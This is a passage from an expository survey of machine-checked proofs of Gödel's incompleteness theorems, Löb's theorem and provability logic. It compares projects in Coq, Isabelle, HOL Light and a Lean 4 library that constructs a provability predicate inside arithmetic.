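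- the completeness of GL for finite models with a root, which is a world with access to all the others;
- the limit, consistency and provability lemmas about Solovay's function h, each proved as a theorem of the theory itself.

Most of the earlier projects were aimed at Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which need only some of this.

### A formal system inside a formal system

The main difficulty is nesting. The user of a proof assistant works in the assistant's logic and defines PA there as an object, with a data type of formulas and a definition of which formulas have derivations. Inside PA, numbers in turn code PA's own formulas and proofs. To prove D3, the user has to reason in the assistant about derivations in PA that are themselves about coded derivations. Saitou and Noguchi describe the direct approach as working with "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system",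 and consider it hardly practical. They add that formulas and proofs have no canonical coding as numbers, so the user has to develop a large amount of ad hoc combinatorics.

The equation x + y = y + x is a library fact in the proof assistant's own logic, and a tactic can apply it automatically. Proving it as a theorem of PA requires a derivation from the induction axioms, which the tactics for ordinary arithmetic do not build.

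On paper, D2 is proved by joining two proofs and adding a line. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, carried out this argument in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. To make it easier, Bailitis extended PA with symbols for list operations, such as joining two lists or finding an element by its position. Even so, the argument needed more than twenty auxiliary lemmas derived inside the extended theory, from the commutativity of addition to facts about the position of an element in a joined list. One file takes over half an hour to compile. Bailitis doubts that the proof would have been possible without an existing tool for building such derivations interactively.

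Gödel's first incompleteness theorem avoids much of this because it needs only facts about particular numbers. Suppose a formula F(x, y) represents the successor function, in the sense that the theory proves F(n, n+1) for each particular number n. The theory may still not prove "for all x, F(x, x+1)", since infinitely many separate proofs need not combine into one. Proving D2 inside the theory requires the general statement, because the codes of the two proofs involved are variables, not particular numbers.

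A trick due to Andrzej Mostowski shows that a predicate can be right about every particular sentence and still be useless for this purpose. Starting from a correct formula Proof(p, x), define

Proof′(p, x) := Proof(p, x), and x is not the code of 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, it has no proof of 0 = 1, so the new formula holds for the same proofs as the old one. But PA trivially proves that no p satisfies Proof′ for 0 = 1, so with this predicate it proves its own "consistency". D2 fails because the provability of X and of X → 0 = 1 no longer yields the provability of 0 = 1. This example refuted a conjecture Bailitis had held for much of the project, that a predicate defined only by its behaviour on particular numbers would satisfy the derivability conditions.

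D3 brings a further difficulty. The natural way to show that a Σ1 sentence implies its own provability is by induction on how the sentence is built. A sentence of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)" has φ(x) as a part, and φ(x) has a free variable. For formulas with free variables the claim is false as it stands. If φ(x) is x = 0, the claim becomes

x = 0 → Pr(code of "x = 0").

When x is 0, the left side is true. The right side means that the theory proves the formula x = 0 with x free, and hence that every number is 0. The induction must instead show that φ(x) implies the provability of φ with the numeral for x substituted for the variable. This requires a function, defined inside the theory, from each number to the code of its numeral, and the theory must also prove how this function interacts with substitution. Every proof of D3 that Bailitis examined uses this approach. The Lean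 project does too, but avoids most of the nesting by reasoning about models of the theory instead of derivations in it.

### Proofs of the first incompleteness theorem

Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, using the Boyer-Moore theorem prover. According to O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (2005), he proved it for Z2, a theory of hereditarily finite sets. These are finite sets whose elements are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Bailitis reports that the result also covers consistent finite extensions of Z2. The first theorem does not require D2 or D3.

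O'Connor gave the first machine-checked proof of incompleteness for arithmetic, in Coq. Its base theory, NN, has nine axioms about zero, successor, addition, multiplication and order, and no induction. The theorem covers any decidable theory T that contains NN and can express which formulas are its own axioms. If T is consistent, there is a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute. O'Connor also proved in Coq that PA is consistent, so PA is incomplete.

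The main step was to show that NN can represent every primitive recursive function, meaning only that NN proves the right value for each particular input. Primitive recursive functions are those built from a few simple ones by composition and ordinary recursion, and they include the function that checks a coded proof. To code finite sequences using only addition and multiplication, O'Connor also had to prove the Chinese remainder theorem. Much of the effort went into details that logic textbooks barely mention, such as renaming variables to avoid clashes and replacing every "..." with an explicit recursive definition. O'Connor kept named variables partly so that readers would recognize the definitions and trust that the theorem was the right one.

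Saitou and Noguchi write that O'Connor's implementation assumes as axioms several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem. This does not fit O'Connor's 2005 paper, which claims only the first theorem and discusses how to extend the work to the second. Saitou and Noguchi cite two works by O'Connor, so they may mean the other one, or the code. In either case, the derivability conditions were missing. Their statement that nobody had fully mechanized the incompleteness theorems within arithmetic is correct only if it means both theorems together, because O'Connor's proof of the first takes place entirely in arithmetic.

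John Harrison worked on the first incompleteness theorem in HOL Light at about the same time. In 2005 O'Connor noted that Harrison's theorem applied to every theory that proves all true Σ1 sentences, but that Harrison had not yet shown that any particular theory does so. Bailitis lists a version of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, among the theories covered by Harrison's 2009 book, so the book fills this gap. Harrison also derived the second incompleteness theorem, but assumed the derivability conditions.

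Dominik Kirst and Benjamin Peters found a way to prove the first theorem in Coq without writing out a provability predicate. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, describe the method. It assumes an axiom known as Church's thesis, in a version for Robinson arithmetic: for every function f from numbers to numbers that one can define in Coq's constructive logic, there is a Σ1 formula φ(x, y) such that, for each number n, Robinson arithmetic proves

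for all y, φ(n, y) ↔ y = f(n).

A program that lists the theorems of a theory is easy to write in Coq, and the axiom turns that program into a formula. The proof is then a short computability argument that reduces incompleteness to the undecidability of provability, which Kirst and Marc Hermes had already mechanized.

The method cannot prove the second incompleteness theorem or Löb's theorem, because both depend on how the formula is built. Church's thesis, the axiom used here, gives only a statement about each particular n and does not specify how the formula is built.

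### Abstract conditions

Popescu and Traytel (2021) used Isabelle/HOL to work out what proofs of the incompleteness theorems must assume. In Bailitis's account, they leave formulas, substitution and provability unspecified and state axioms for them. From these axioms they derive a fixed-point lemma and several versions of both theorems. One version of the second theorem, due to Robert Jeroslow, does not use D2 and concerns a different consistency sentence, which states that the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. Jeroslow pointed out that this approach is too weak for Löb's theorem, so it would not help with GL, where Löb's theorem is an axiom.

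Such an abstract theorem applies to PA only once someone has proved that PA's provability predicate meets the assumptions, and proving D3 is most of that work. The abstraction is still useful because it separates the general argument from the coding, as the Lean project also does.

### Paulson's second incompleteness theorem

Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021, originally published in 2015) describes the first mechanized proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Paulson proves the theorem for HF, a theory of hereditarily finite sets. Its language has a symbol 0 for the empty set and an operation x ◁ y that inserts y into the set x. HF has three axioms. Two characterize 0 and the insertion operation, and the third is an induction principle, by which a property holds of every set if it holds of 0 and holds of x ◁ y whenever it holds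 of x and y.

HF and PA are equally strong, since each can interpret the other. But formulas and proofs are much easier to code as sets, because pairs and sequences are standard set-theoretic constructions. In PA, even coding a list of numbers requires some number theory, which one would have to derive inside PA.

Paulson's development proves both theorems in just under 12,400 lines. It follows a detailed exposition by Stanisław Świerczkowski and includes the facts about provability that Solovay's proof needs:

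- HF proves every true Σ sentence, where Σ sentences are the set-theoretic counterpart of Σ1 sentences.
- HF proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is provable.
- For every Σ sentence X, HF proves X → Pr(X).

The last of these gives D3, and Paulson reports that proving it seemed to require lengthy deductions inside the HF calculus. Even stating the second theorem requires a complete definition of provability in HF, which Paulson compares to a computer program many pages long.

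Paulson handled variables more efficiently than O'Connor by using an Isabelle package that treats formulas as identical if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. With this package, he could prove in two steps that two substitutions can be carried out in either order. Paulson notes that O'Connor had to prove this together with two other facts, in a 1,900-line induction.

Saitou and Noguchi note that Paulson's proof of the second incompleteness theorem uses hereditarily finite sets (HF) rather than arithmetic, as Paulson says in his abstract. The proof is complete and needs no extra assumptions, but it is about a different theory from PA. To carry the result over to PA, one would have to mechanize the interpretation between the two theories and prove in PA that the translation of HF's provability predicate behaves as required.

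### Löb's theorem in Isabelle and Coq

Paulson derived the second incompleteness theorem directly and did not prove Löb's theorem. Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's development in slightly more than 100 lines of Isabelle. The addition was short because Paulson had already mechanized the fixed-point lemma and the derivability conditions.

Bailitis's larger aim was to prove a similar result in Coq for a theory closer to ordinary arithmetic. In Coq, the thesis proves Löb's theorem for any theory and predicate that satisfy the fixed-point lemma and the three derivability conditions. It also defines a concrete predicate for PA with list operations and proves D1 and D2 for it, but not D3. Bailitis expected D3 to be even harder to prove in arithmetic than in HF.

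The Coq development also assumes a formula that recognizes the theory's axioms instead of constructing one. It doesn't define truth for formulas of the extended language, so neither the soundness of the predicate nor the Σ1-soundness that Solovay's theorem requires can yet be stated.

Bailitis and colleagues presented these results at a conference in June 2025. In their abstract, they announce an "internal" provability predicate for the extended version of PA. By their definition, an internal predicate satisfies all three conditions, but they leave D3 to future work, so their claim should be read as covering only D1 and D2.

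When submitting the thesis on 20 August 2024, Bailitis knew of no mechanization of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem without extra axioms other than Paulson's. The Lean project completed one in arithmetic fifteen days later.

Bailitis also describes a 2016 proof of Löb's theorem by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein in the proof assistant Agda. The proof concerns type theory, where a proposition is a type and proving it means constructing an element of that type. One version assumes a quine, a program that outputs its own source code, and another assumes a quotation function. The proof provides no provability predicate for arithmetic.

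Saitou and Noguchi state that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously mechanized any of the arithmetical side of provability logic. Bailitis's Isabelle proof of Löb's theorem for a concrete predicate may be an exception, since that theorem is the main ingredient in the soundness of GL. But Bailitis's work does not involve modal formulas or realizations, and it does not include any part of the completeness proof.

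### The modal half in HOL Light

Maggesi and Perini Brogi mechanized Segerberg's theorem, the completeness of GL for finite models. They started from Harrison's definitions of modal formulas and models in HOL Light. They knew of no earlier mechanized proof of the theorem.

For many modal logics, the standard proof builds a single large model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. A set is consistent if the logic cannot derive a contradiction from it, and maximal if adding any further formula would make it inconsistent. This fails for GL. Consider the infinite set

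◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), and so on.

Every finite subset of this set is true at some world of a finite GL-model. Since a derivation uses only finitely many formulas, the whole set is consistent. But a world where the whole set is true would have access to a world where p₀ is true, which would have access to one where p₁ is true, and so on in an infinite chain, which GL-models do not allow. So no world of a GL-model satisfies a maximal consistent set containing these formulas.

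The usual remedy, which Boolos also adopts, is to consider only the finitely many subformulas of the formula A to be refuted, together with their negations. Maggesi and Perini Brogi do the same but build the worlds differently. Boolos only sketches how to extend a consistent set to a maximal one, using a syntactic manipulation that Maggesi and Perini Brogi expected to be tedious to mechanize. They use finite lists without repetitions instead of sets. To extend a consistent list, they go through the subformulas of A one at a time, adding each subformula if the result is consistent and its negation otherwise. The resulting lists are the worlds of the model.

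A world w has access to a world x if two conditions hold:

- whenever □B is in w, both B and □B are in x;
- some formula □E is in x while its negation is in w.

The first condition makes the relation transitive, and the second prevents a world from accessing itself. We still have to show that membership agrees with truth. The hard case is a subformula □B of A that is missing from w, where we need an accessible world without B. We start with a list containing ¬B, □B, and both C and □C for every □C in w. If this list were inconsistent, GL would prove that the formulas C and □C together imply □B → B. Then the formulas □C in w would imply □(□B → B) and hence, by Löb's axiom, □B, so □B would be in w, contrary to assumption. The list is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to a world x. The second condition for access holds because □B is in x and ¬□B is in w.

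For this argument, Maggesi and Perini Brogi first had to prove about 120 lemmas inside GL, most of them standard facts about propositional or modal logic. HOL Light proved some of them automatically, but in other cases it could not find the obvious middle formula B needed to derive A → C from A → B and B → C.

They also wrote a program that searches for proofs in GL. It re-proved 56 of these lemmas in about 3.5 seconds and proved the modal form of the second incompleteness theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, in a few seconds. When it finds a proof, HOL Light's kernel checks the result. When it fails, it prints the data for a countermodel, but HOL Light does not check that the countermodel works. The claim that the search always terminates with the correct answer relies on an earlier proof by Sara Negri that was not machine-checked.

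Maggesi and Perini Brogi discuss Solovay's theorem only as background. In *A Formal Proof of Modal Completeness for Provability Logic* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, they note that Solovay's technique was still the main strategy for proving arithmetical completeness, and that it does not work for some theories, including Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA. They knew of no alternative for those theories then.

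Their completeness theorem is not stated for rooted models, but an earlier theorem of theirs would justify cutting a countermodel down to a world w where A fails and the worlds accessible from w. They had proved that worlds matched by a bisimulation make the same modal formulas true. A bisimulation matches worlds of two models so that matched worlds agree on all variables and each move from one to an accessible world has a matching move from the other. Matching each remaining world with itself gives a bisimulation between the smaller model and the original, so A still fails at w.

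### Could Solovay's theorem have been built on Paulson's work?

By 2024, Paulson had proved the derivability conditions for HF, and Bailitis had added Löb's theorem. To complete the easy half of Solovay's theorem for HF, it remained only to define modal formulas and realizations in Isabelle and to prove, by a short derivation from D2, D3 and Löb's theorem, that every realization of Löb's axiom is a theorem of HF.

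The hard half of the theorem needed considerably more. Paulson's development had one advantage over Bailitis's Coq work, a definition of truth for HF formulas. It could have helped with the parts of Solovay's argument that take place outside the theory, including the appeal to Σ1-soundness. But someone would have had to redo Maggesi and Perini Brogi's completeness proof for GL in Isabelle. They thought it would transfer easily to related proof assistants with similar automation, so this was probably the smaller part of the task.

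The fixed-point lemma would also have needed to be extended, either to several sentences at once or to formulas with a free variable. Neither extension seems fundamentally difficult. In the Coq work, Bailitis proved a more general fixed-point lemma on paper and expected mechanizing it to be tedious but not hard.

The function h goes through proofs in the order of their codes. This is a problem in HF, where the codes are sets and do not already come in order, as the numbers used in PA do. The second incompleteness theorem is only about whether a proof exists, so formalizing it does not require ordering the codes.

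One could define an ordering of all sets inside HF. One could also change the rule for h to use the nesting depth of sets, since only finitely many sets have a depth below any given n. At stage n, h would check every set of depth below n and move to the lowest-numbered accessible world j for which one of them codes a proof of ¬σ_j. The three lemmas would still hold, by nearly the same arguments. Either approach requires proving in HF that the ordering or the depth behaves as expected.

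The lemmas about h would probably have taken the most work. They state that h has a value at every stage, obeys its rule and eventually stops moving, and each would have to be proved in HF by a derivation in Paulson's calculus. Paulson had to re-prove a few basic facts of set theory inside that calculus and described the effort as "infinitely greater" than proving them in Isabelle. Nothing in his development rules out a proof of Solovay's theorem for HF, but it offers no easy way to produce these derivations.

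The table shows how far each project got. "Single" means a fixed-point lemma for one sentence at a time, and a dash means the published descriptions contain no such result.

| Project | Theory | Pr with D1 and D2 | D3 | Fixed points | Completeness of GL | Solovay lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar | Z2 (finite sets) | first theorem only | – | – | – | – |
| O'Connor | NN and PA | Pr, but not D2 | – | single | – | – |
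| Harrison | several, including Robinson arithmetic | Pr; conditions assumed | assumed | single | – | – |
| Kirst and Peters | Robinson arithmetic | no explicit Pr | – | – | – | – |
| Popescu and Traytel | unspecified | assumed | assumed | single | – | – |
| Paulson | HF (finite sets) | yes | yes | single | – | – |
| Bailitis, in Isabelle | HF | from Paulson | from Paulson | from Paulson | – | – |
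| Bailitis, in Coq | PA with list operations | yes, assuming a formula for the axioms | – | single, for Robinson arithmetic | – | – |
| Maggesi and Perini Brogi | none | – | – | – | yes, for all finite models | – |

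## The Lean project: building the provability predicate inside arithmetic

Paulson and Bailitis each spent much of their effort on derivations inside a formal calculus. In *The hereditarily finite sets*, Paulson (2022) compares this to working with a proof assistant from 40 years ago. Saitou and Noguchi avoid most such derivations in Formalized Formal Logic, their library of mathematical logic written in Lean 4. To show that IΣ1 or PA proves a sentence, they usually show that the sentence is true in every model of the theory, then apply a general theorem to conclude that the theory proves it.

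### Arguing in an arbitrary model

A model of IΣ1 is a collection V of objects with a 0, a 1, an addition, a multiplication and an order that make every axiom of IΣ1 true. The natural numbers form one model. Others also contain non-standard numbers. Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic states that a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all the theory's models. It is a different result from the completeness theorems of Segerberg and Solovay. The library contains its own proof of Gödel's theorem, according to its *Foundation* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index.

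*Arithmetic*, a chapter of the Formalized Formal Logic documentation, illustrates the method by showing that IΣ1 proves that 2^x exists for every x. Suppose we have a formula E(x, y) that expresses y = 2^x, and let V be any model of IΣ1.

1. The property "there is a y with E(x, y)" is Σ1, so V satisfies induction for it.
2. The property holds for x = 0, with y = 1.
3. If it holds for x with some y, it holds for x + 1 with 2y.
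4. By induction, it holds for every x in V.

We assumed only that V is a model of IΣ1, so the sentence "for every x there is a y with E(x, y)" is true in every such model. By the completeness theorem, IΣ1 proves it. In Lean, the user has to supply only the first three steps.

A direct proof would have to start from the induction axiom for this formula and apply the rules of the calculus one at a time. The model V is an ordinary mathematical structure, so the user can reason about it with Lean's usual tactics. Its elements obey the laws of an ordered semiring, and many results on algebra in Mathlib, Lean's community-built library of mathematics, apply to them directly. The user can also define new functions on V freely, whereas in a formal derivation the user would have to extend the language for each new function or translate it back into addition and multiplication.

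Some syntactic work remains because IΣ1 has induction only for Σ1 formulas, so every use of induction in V requires knowing that some Σ1 formula defines the property. Which formula it is usually doesn't matter. Saitou and Noguchi use Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, to infer from a property's definition that a suitable formula exists. Their definition of Σ1 is slightly broader than the usual one, since it also allows conjunctions, disjunctions and bounded quantifiers outside the existential quantifiers. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, which announced the project's incompleteness proofs, Saitou (writing as Palalansoukî, 2024) notes that this does not change the strength of IΣ1.

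The second incompleteness theorem is about a particular sentence, Con(T), so it needs an explicit formula. The user must write one formula without reference to any model, then prove that it holds in each model V exactly when V contains no code of a proof of 0 = 1. We can also define this property separately in each model, but those definitions do not amount to a sentence.

The completeness theorem shows that a derivation exists without constructing it. This is enough for Solovay's theorem, which concerns only which sentences are provable. Saitou and Noguchi still consider the direct approach worthwhile, because its operations on formulas and proofs are constructive and work in much weaker theories than IΣ1.

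### Exponentiation and finite sets

The language of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, +, ·, < and =. To code formulas and proofs as numbers, the project first constructs a Δ0 formula E(x, y) that defines y = 2^x. Δ0 means that all the formula's quantifiers have bounds, as in "there is a z < t".

The obvious definition of y = 2^x is that starting from 1 and doubling x times gives y. A formula can express this by asserting that there is a number that codes the sequence 1, 2, 4, ..., y. But the terms have about x²/2 binary digits altogether, so a number that codes the sequence is roughly as large as 2^(x²/2). No fixed power of y is that large for every x, so a Δ0 formula cannot set a high enough bound on the quantifier.

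Palalansoukî explains that the solution is to calculate powers by recursion on the binary digits of the exponent:

- 2^0 = 1;
- 2^(2n) = 2^n · 2^n;
- 2^(2n+1) = 2 · 2^n · 2^n.

Each step roughly halves the exponent, so the powers together have about x + x/2 + x/4 + ... digits, which is less than 2x plus a small amount for each step. A number not much larger than y² can therefore code them. In the formula that Saitou and Noguchi print, the numbers that record the calculation may be as large as y⁴. Haim Gaifman and Costas Dimitracopoulos proved that such a formula exists. Induction for Δ0 formulas is enough to prove that E behaves as expected, for example that E(x, y) implies E(x+1, 2y). Proving that 2^x exists for every x requires Σ1 induction, as in the example above.

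With exponentiation available, every number can code a finite set of numbers. The number i belongs to the set coded by a if the digit for 2^i in the binary expansion of a is 1. For example, 13 = 2^0 + 2^2 + 2^3, so it codes {0, 2, 3}. Since the members of a set are numbers, they code sets too. This coding, due to Wilhelm Ackermann, provides all the hereditarily finite sets.

Formalized Formal Logic's *ISigma1* gives the main tool for constructing sets. For every Σ1 or Π1 property P and every number a in V, there is a set whose members are exactly the numbers below a that have property P. (A Π1 property is the negation of a Σ1 one.) The project uses this to define unions, products, functions and sequences. It then proves that V allows definition by primitive recursion. Given Σ1 functions f and g, there is a Σ1 function F with F(0) = f and F(u+1) = g(u, F(u)), where all three may depend on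 further parameters.

Working inside arithmetic, Saitou and Noguchi thus get the convenient coding that Paulson got from his choice of base theory, but they first have to develop exponentiation and binary digits.

### Inductive definitions

Terms, formulas and proofs are all defined inductively, from simple objects and rules for building larger ones. The project proves one general theorem that covers all three. Suppose an operation Φ takes a class C of elements of V and returns the class of everything that can be built from C in one step. For terms, Φ(C) contains the codes of the variables and of 0 and 1, together with the codes of s + t and s · t for all s and t in C. We want a class Fix that satisfies Φ(Fix) = Fix.

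Such a class exists, with a Σ1 definition, if Φ meets three conditions:

- **Definability.** When C is a finite set with code c, the statement "x belongs to Φ(C)" has a Δ1 definition in x and c. A Δ1 property has both a Σ1 and a Π1 definition, which makes it mechanically decidable.
- **Monotonicity.** If C is contained in C′, then Φ(C) is contained in Φ(C′).
- **Finiteness.** If x belongs to Φ(C), it already belongs to Φ applied to the members of C below some number m.

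These conditions suffice because Fix can be constructed in stages. Stage 0 is the empty set, and stage s+1 contains each x ≤ s that belongs to Φ(stage s). By the definability condition, every stage is a finite set with a code, and primitive recursion provides a Σ1 formula for "x belongs to stage s". Fix is the union of the stages. If x belongs to Φ(Fix), then by finiteness it depends only on members of Fix below some m. All of these appear by some stage, so x appears at a later one. Conversely, everything in Fix belongs to Φ(Fix) by monotonicity.

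Terms satisfy a stronger condition, which Saitou and Noguchi call strong finiteness. If x belongs to Φ(C), then it belongs to Φ applied to the members of C below x. This holds because a term has a larger code than its parts. If x ever appears, it therefore appears by stage x+1, so we can decide membership by computing the stages up to x+1, and Fix is Δ1.

Strong finiteness also justifies structural induction in V, so a Σ1 or Π1 property holds for every member of Fix if each building step preserves it. Lean's own induction over formulas cannot replace this principle, because a non-standard model contains codes of "formulas" with a non-standard number of symbols, which correspond to no actual formula.

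### Blueprint and Construction

The fixed-point theorem must produce both an explicit formula and a class in each model, so the project splits each inductive definition into two Lean structures.

A Blueprint consists of a Δ1 formula for the statement "x belongs to Φ(C)", with variables for x, the code of C and any parameters. It is pure syntax. A Construction for a given Blueprint and model V contains the operation Φ on V and proofs that the Blueprint's formula defines Φ in V and that Φ is monotone. The user proves finiteness or strong finiteness separately.

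The library generates a formula for Fix from a Blueprint and, given a Construction, proves that this formula defines the right class in V. The user can then reason about the class in V with ordinary mathematics, while the formula is the same in every model. Primitive recursion works the same way, except that its Blueprint contains one formula for the starting value and another for the recursion step.

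### From formulas to Pr

The project needs formulas at two levels. The outer level is a Lean data type of actual formulas, used to state theorems such as "PA does not prove Con(PA)". The inner level consists of codes of formulas in V, and these codes can be non-standard. A quotation function maps each actual formula to its code.

At the outer level, Saitou and Noguchi number bound variables instead of naming them, so they do not have to rename variables as O'Connor did. Free variables can come from any type. Taking them from V gives formulas with elements of V as parameters, which is convenient for arguments in a model.

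The project also uses a proof system with few rules, a version of Tait's calculus. Each line of a derivation is a finite set of formulas, read as a disjunction. Negation is not a primitive symbol. Instead, every relation symbol has a negated partner, and the negation of a longer formula is defined by the usual rules for moving negation inwards, such as replacing ¬(A ∧ B) with ¬A ∨ ¬B.

Formalized Formal Logic's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* describes the order of construction inside V. Codes of terms come first, followed by codes of formulas and operations on them such as substitution. The last fixed point is the class of coded derivations from a theory T. For example, one rule is cut, which combines a derivation of p with a derivation of ¬p, where either line may contain further formulas. The number

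⟨s, 8, p, d1, d2⟩ + 1

codes a derivation of the set s that ends with a cut. Here 8 is the number of the rule, p is the formula that the cut removes, and d1 and d2 code the derivations of the two premises. Because of the added 1, the code of a derivation is always larger than those of its parts, as strong finiteness requires.

A formula x is provable from T in V if V contains a coded derivation whose last line is the set {x}. The predicate Pr(x) expresses this as a Σ1 formula of the form "there is a d such that d is a derivation of {x}". The construction requires T to be Δ1-definable, meaning that a Δ1 formula defines its set of axioms. Saitou and Noguchi prove that PA and IΣ1 are Δ1-definable.

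The notes page *FormalizedFormalLogic/Foundation* (2024) records that the library had about 78,000 lines of code in February 2026, and that the largest file was the basic one on coded formulas. The total includes many parts of logic that the incompleteness theorems do not use, so it is not comparable with the size of Paulson's development.

### The derivability conditions

It is enough to verify each condition in an arbitrary model V of IΣ1. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, IΣ1 then proves the corresponding sentence about T.

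**D1.** If T proves X, then X has an actual derivation, and induction on its steps shows that V contains its code. So Pr(X) is true in V.

**D2.** Suppose V contains coded derivations of X → Y and of X. Applying the rules of the calculus to these two codes gives a derivation of Y whose last step is a cut on X. A derivation here is a tree that contains the derivations of its premises, rather than a list of lines as in Bailitis, so the new code contains both old codes unchanged.

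**D3.** Saitou and Noguchi prove formalized Σ1-completeness, which says that if a Σ1 sentence X is true in V, then V contains a coded derivation of X from T. As in earlier proofs of D3, the induction replaces free variables with numerals, which here stand for elements of V. For example, if "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true in V, then φ(a) is true for some a in V. By the induction hypothesis, V contains a derivation of φ with the numeral for a in place of x, and the coded rule for existential quantifiers extends it to a derivation of the whole sentence. Even simple facts such as a + b = c need an induction in V, because a and b may be non-standard.

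D3 is the special case of formalized Σ1-completeness where X is Pr(Y). The Lean proof requires T to contain PA⁻, the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order without induction. Saitou and Noguchi note that nobody knows whether formalized Σ1-completeness holds in S¹₂, a much weaker theory than IΣ1. Proving D3 in S¹₂ requires a sharper version of the principle for a smaller class of formulas.

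The proofs of D1 to D3 still refer to coded derivations, but those derivations are now elements of V, so a second formal derivation no longer has to describe them. The model-theoretic method therefore removes one of the three nested levels. It still requires choosing a coding and proving facts about it, but Saitou and Noguchi find that it makes this manageable.

### The abstract provability interface

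The library uses an abstract definition to keep the general arguments about provability apart from the coding. Let T₀ be a base theory and T the theory whose provability is under discussion. A provability predicate for T over T₀ is any formula B(x) that satisfies D1: if T proves X, then T₀ proves B(X). D2 and D3 are optional, as statements that T₀ proves about B. So are two further conditions:

- **Kre** (Kreisel's condition). If T proves B(X), then T proves X.
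- **Ros.** If T refutes X, then T₀ proves ¬B(X).

The standard predicate Pr satisfies D2 and D3, and a Rosser predicate satisfies Ros. Pr also satisfies Kre if T is Σ1-sound. In that case, if T proves Pr(X), then Pr(X) is true, so an ordinary natural number codes a derivation of X, and decoding it gives an actual derivation.

T₀ and T are separate because IΣ1 can prove D1 to D3 about a stronger theory such as PA. They may also have different languages. D1 and D2 then still make sense, but D3 does not, because B(X) may not be a sentence of T's language.

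A second abstract definition states what it means for T₀ to have fixed points. With both definitions, the incompleteness theorems have short proofs. Assume that T is consistent and contains T₀, and let G be a sentence such that T₀ proves G ↔ ¬B(G).

If T proved G, then T₀ would prove B(G) by D1, and T would prove both B(G) and ¬B(G), contradicting consistency. So T does not prove G. If T proved ¬G, it would prove B(G), and then G by Kre, which also contradicts consistency. So under Kre, T does not refute G either.

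The proof of the second theorem uses D2 and D3 to show in T₀ that G is equivalent to ¬B(0 = 1), the consistency sentence for B. Since T does not prove G, it does not prove ¬B(0 = 1) either.

The library derives Löb's theorem and its formalized version from the same assumptions. In the formalized version, T₀ proves B(B(X) → X) → B(X). This is the translation of Löb's axiom, so the soundness of GL can be proved at the abstract level. Changing the coding later would affect the proofs of D1 to D3, but not the arguments that use only these conditions.

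Saitou and Noguchi cite Popescu and Traytel's abstract development in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* as a precedent, and also supply the concrete provability predicate for arithmetic. This lets them state Jeroslow's version of the second incompleteness theorem for actual theories. If T contains IΣ1 and is Δ1-definable and consistent, then T does not prove that no sentence is both provable and refutable in T.

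### Three fixed-point lemmas

The interface requires fixed points, and the library constructs them for every theory T that contains IΣ1. Let θ(x) be a formula with one free variable, and define

D(x) is the formula "for every y, if y is the code of the formula obtained by substituting the numeral for x for the variable in the formula coded by x, then θ(y)".

Let F be the sentence D(d), where d is the code of D. To find the y that D(d) mentions, we take the formula with code d, which is D, and substitute the numeral for d. The result is D(d), which is F itself. T proves that this substitution has exactly one result, and therefore that

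F ↔ θ(code of F).

The definition of substitution inside IΣ1 already supplies everything this argument requires.

The library also proves the two extensions of the lemma that serve to construct Solovay sentences. In the simultaneous version, for formulas θ_1 to θ_k, T proves

F_i ↔ θ_i(codes of F_1 to F_k)

for every i. For example, it gives two sentences A and B such that T proves A ↔ ¬Pr(B) and B ↔ Pr(A). The usual proof extends the trick above: each D_i has k variables, and F_i comes from substituting the codes of all the formulas D_1 to D_k into D_i.

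In the parameterized version, the fixed point is a formula F(y), and T proves

for every y, F(y) ↔ θ(code of F, y).

The library allows any number of parameters in place of the single y. Saitou and Noguchi include the simultaneous and parameterized versions because their proof of arithmetical completeness needs them.

The lemma also gives a result about the length of proofs. Let f be a Σ1-definable function, e a number, and G a sentence equivalent to "no T-proof of G has a code below f(e)". Assume that T is Δ1-definable and Σ1-sound and contains IΣ1. If G had a proof that short, T would prove a sentence that a finite check refutes, which is impossible for a Σ1-sound theory. So G is true, and T can prove it by carrying out the finite check, but every proof of G has a code of at least f(e). Saitou and Noguchi apply this to a function that grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.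 For large e, the resulting sentences are provable, but their proofs are too long for anyone to write down.

### The incompleteness theorems and their hypotheses

The first incompleteness theorem holds even for extremely weak theories, and the library proves it for extensions of R₀, a theory introduced by Alan Cobham. Apart from the usual axioms for equality, R₀ contains only axioms about particular numbers:

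- the correct value of n + m and n · m for all particular numbers n and m;
- n ≠ m whenever n and m are different;
- for each n, the statement that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1.

R₀ has no induction and no general laws such as x + y = y + x. The proof therefore does not use D2, D3 or the fixed-point lemma. Its main step is to show that if T contains R₀ and is Σ1-sound, then for every set S whose members a program can list, there is a formula R(x) such that n belongs to S exactly when T proves R(n).

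Let S be the set of codes of formulas φ(x) for which T refutes φ(code of φ). A program can list S by searching through the proofs of T, so S has a formula R(x) of this kind. Let r be the code of R. T proves R(r) exactly when r belongs to S, which holds exactly when T refutes R(r). Since T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R(r).

The table lists the main theorems with their exact hypotheses. "Contains" allows T to be the weaker theory itself.

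| Theorem | Conditions on T | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First incompleteness | contains R₀, Δ1-definable, Σ1-sound | T neither proves nor refutes some sentence |
| First, in Rosser's version | contains IΣ1, Δ1-definable, consistent | T neither proves nor refutes some sentence |
| Second incompleteness | contains IΣ1, Δ1-definable, consistent | T does not prove Con(T) |
| Independence of consistency | contains IΣ1, Δ1-definable, Σ1-sound | T neither proves nor refutes Con(T) |
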